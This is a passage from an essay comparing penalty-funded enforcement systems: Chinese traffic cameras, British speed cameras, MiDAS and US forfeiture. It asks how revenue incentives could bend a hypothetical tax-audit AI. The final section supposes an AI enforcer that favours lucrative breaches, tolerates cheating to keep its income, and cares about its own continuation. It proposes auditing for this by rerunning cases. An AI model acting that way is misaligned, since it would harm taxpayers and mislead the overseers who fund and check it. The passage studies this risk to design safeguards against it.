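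Beijing has responded with rules and campaigns. A law in force since July 2021 requires agencies to review their enforcement cameras, mark them clearly and publish their locations. In February 2024 the central government banned targets for fines and told local governments to switch off unlawful or unnecessary cameras by the end of the year. A 2025 campaign targeted officials who inspected companies, fined them or seized their property for profit, including police who crossed provincial borders to do it. A revised public order law, in force since January 2026, forbids tying police funding to the fines they collect.

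The repetition suggests that the earlier rules didn't work very well. Local governments have to carry out these campaigns, and many need the money. China also lacks a published evaluation like Britain's, so it's hard to say how many cameras were for safety and how many for income.

### Who chose, who collected and who could stop it

| | Who chose the settings | Who got the money | Who could stop it |
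| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British cameras, 2000–07 | Local partnerships, under national siting rules | The partnership up to its costs, then the Treasury | The transport secretary |
| MiDAS | The unemployment agency | An account that the legislature spent | The agency, the courts, the legislature |
| American forfeiture | Police officers and their chiefs | Police, minus what the county took back | State legislatures, with a federal loophole |
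| Chinese traffic cameras | Local traffic police | The local treasury, which often shared it | Beijing, through local officials |

The cameras in Foshan and Oxfordshire served much the same purpose. But in Britain, the people who chose the sites had to show a record of crashes, and they gained nothing from a ticket once they had covered their costs.

Penalty income did not free any of these enforcers from outside control. A minister ended netting off with one announcement, American counties took back much of what the police seized, and Michigan's legislators spent the money in the agency's account on their own priorities.

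### Would the money bend an AI?

A tax-audit AI that is indifferent to its budget would have no reason to act like police in a county with a deficit, unless its instructions or training rewarded it for bringing in money.

But MiDAS had no financial motive either. Its false findings came from choices people made, above all the choice to treat silence as guilt. The tax-audit AI would have many similar settings, such as how long a taxpayer has to reply, what happens if they don't, and which cases come first. Officials who needed the income could adjust any of them without touching the founders' rule. The system would then apply the change to every case, and no individual auditor could quietly refuse to apply it.

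Money could also influence the AI through its training data. Suppose the agency retrains the AI each year and counts an audit as successful if the taxpayer paid. People who can't afford to contest an audit would then look like good targets, even though nobody had decided to target them.

Successful enforcement also reduces the enforcer's income. Suppose a statute lets the AI keep one-fifteenth of the $3 billion its audits bring in, which covers its $200 million computing bill. If evasion fell by 32 percent, as speeding did at the British camera sites, its income would drop to $136 million, enough for 3.4 million audits instead of five million. Some people would probably start cheating again, and income would recover. An enforcer funded by a fixed share of what it collects would tend to settle at the level of cheating that covered its costs, even if neither the software nor its operators aimed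 for that.

An automated enforcer whose goal was to keep enforcing for decades would be easier to corrupt. It would have the same reason as a police chief to favour breaches that bring in money, and would probably be more patient. An inspector could check for this by rerunning closed cases, as in the test for budget cuts, with a note added saying that the system keeps a tenth of every penalty.

The British rule avoids much of this. If the tax-audit AI could reclaim only its costs, an extra finding would earn it nothing, and collections would have to fall by over 90 percent before it ran short of money. An independent party would have to check those costs, since an enforcer that can reclaim whatever it spends has little reason to spend less.

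The founders would also have to decide where the surplus goes. In Britain it went into the national treasury, where it was too small for anyone to miss. Michigan's surplus paid for a named training programme, and the legislators who voted on refunds would have had to find that programme another source of money.
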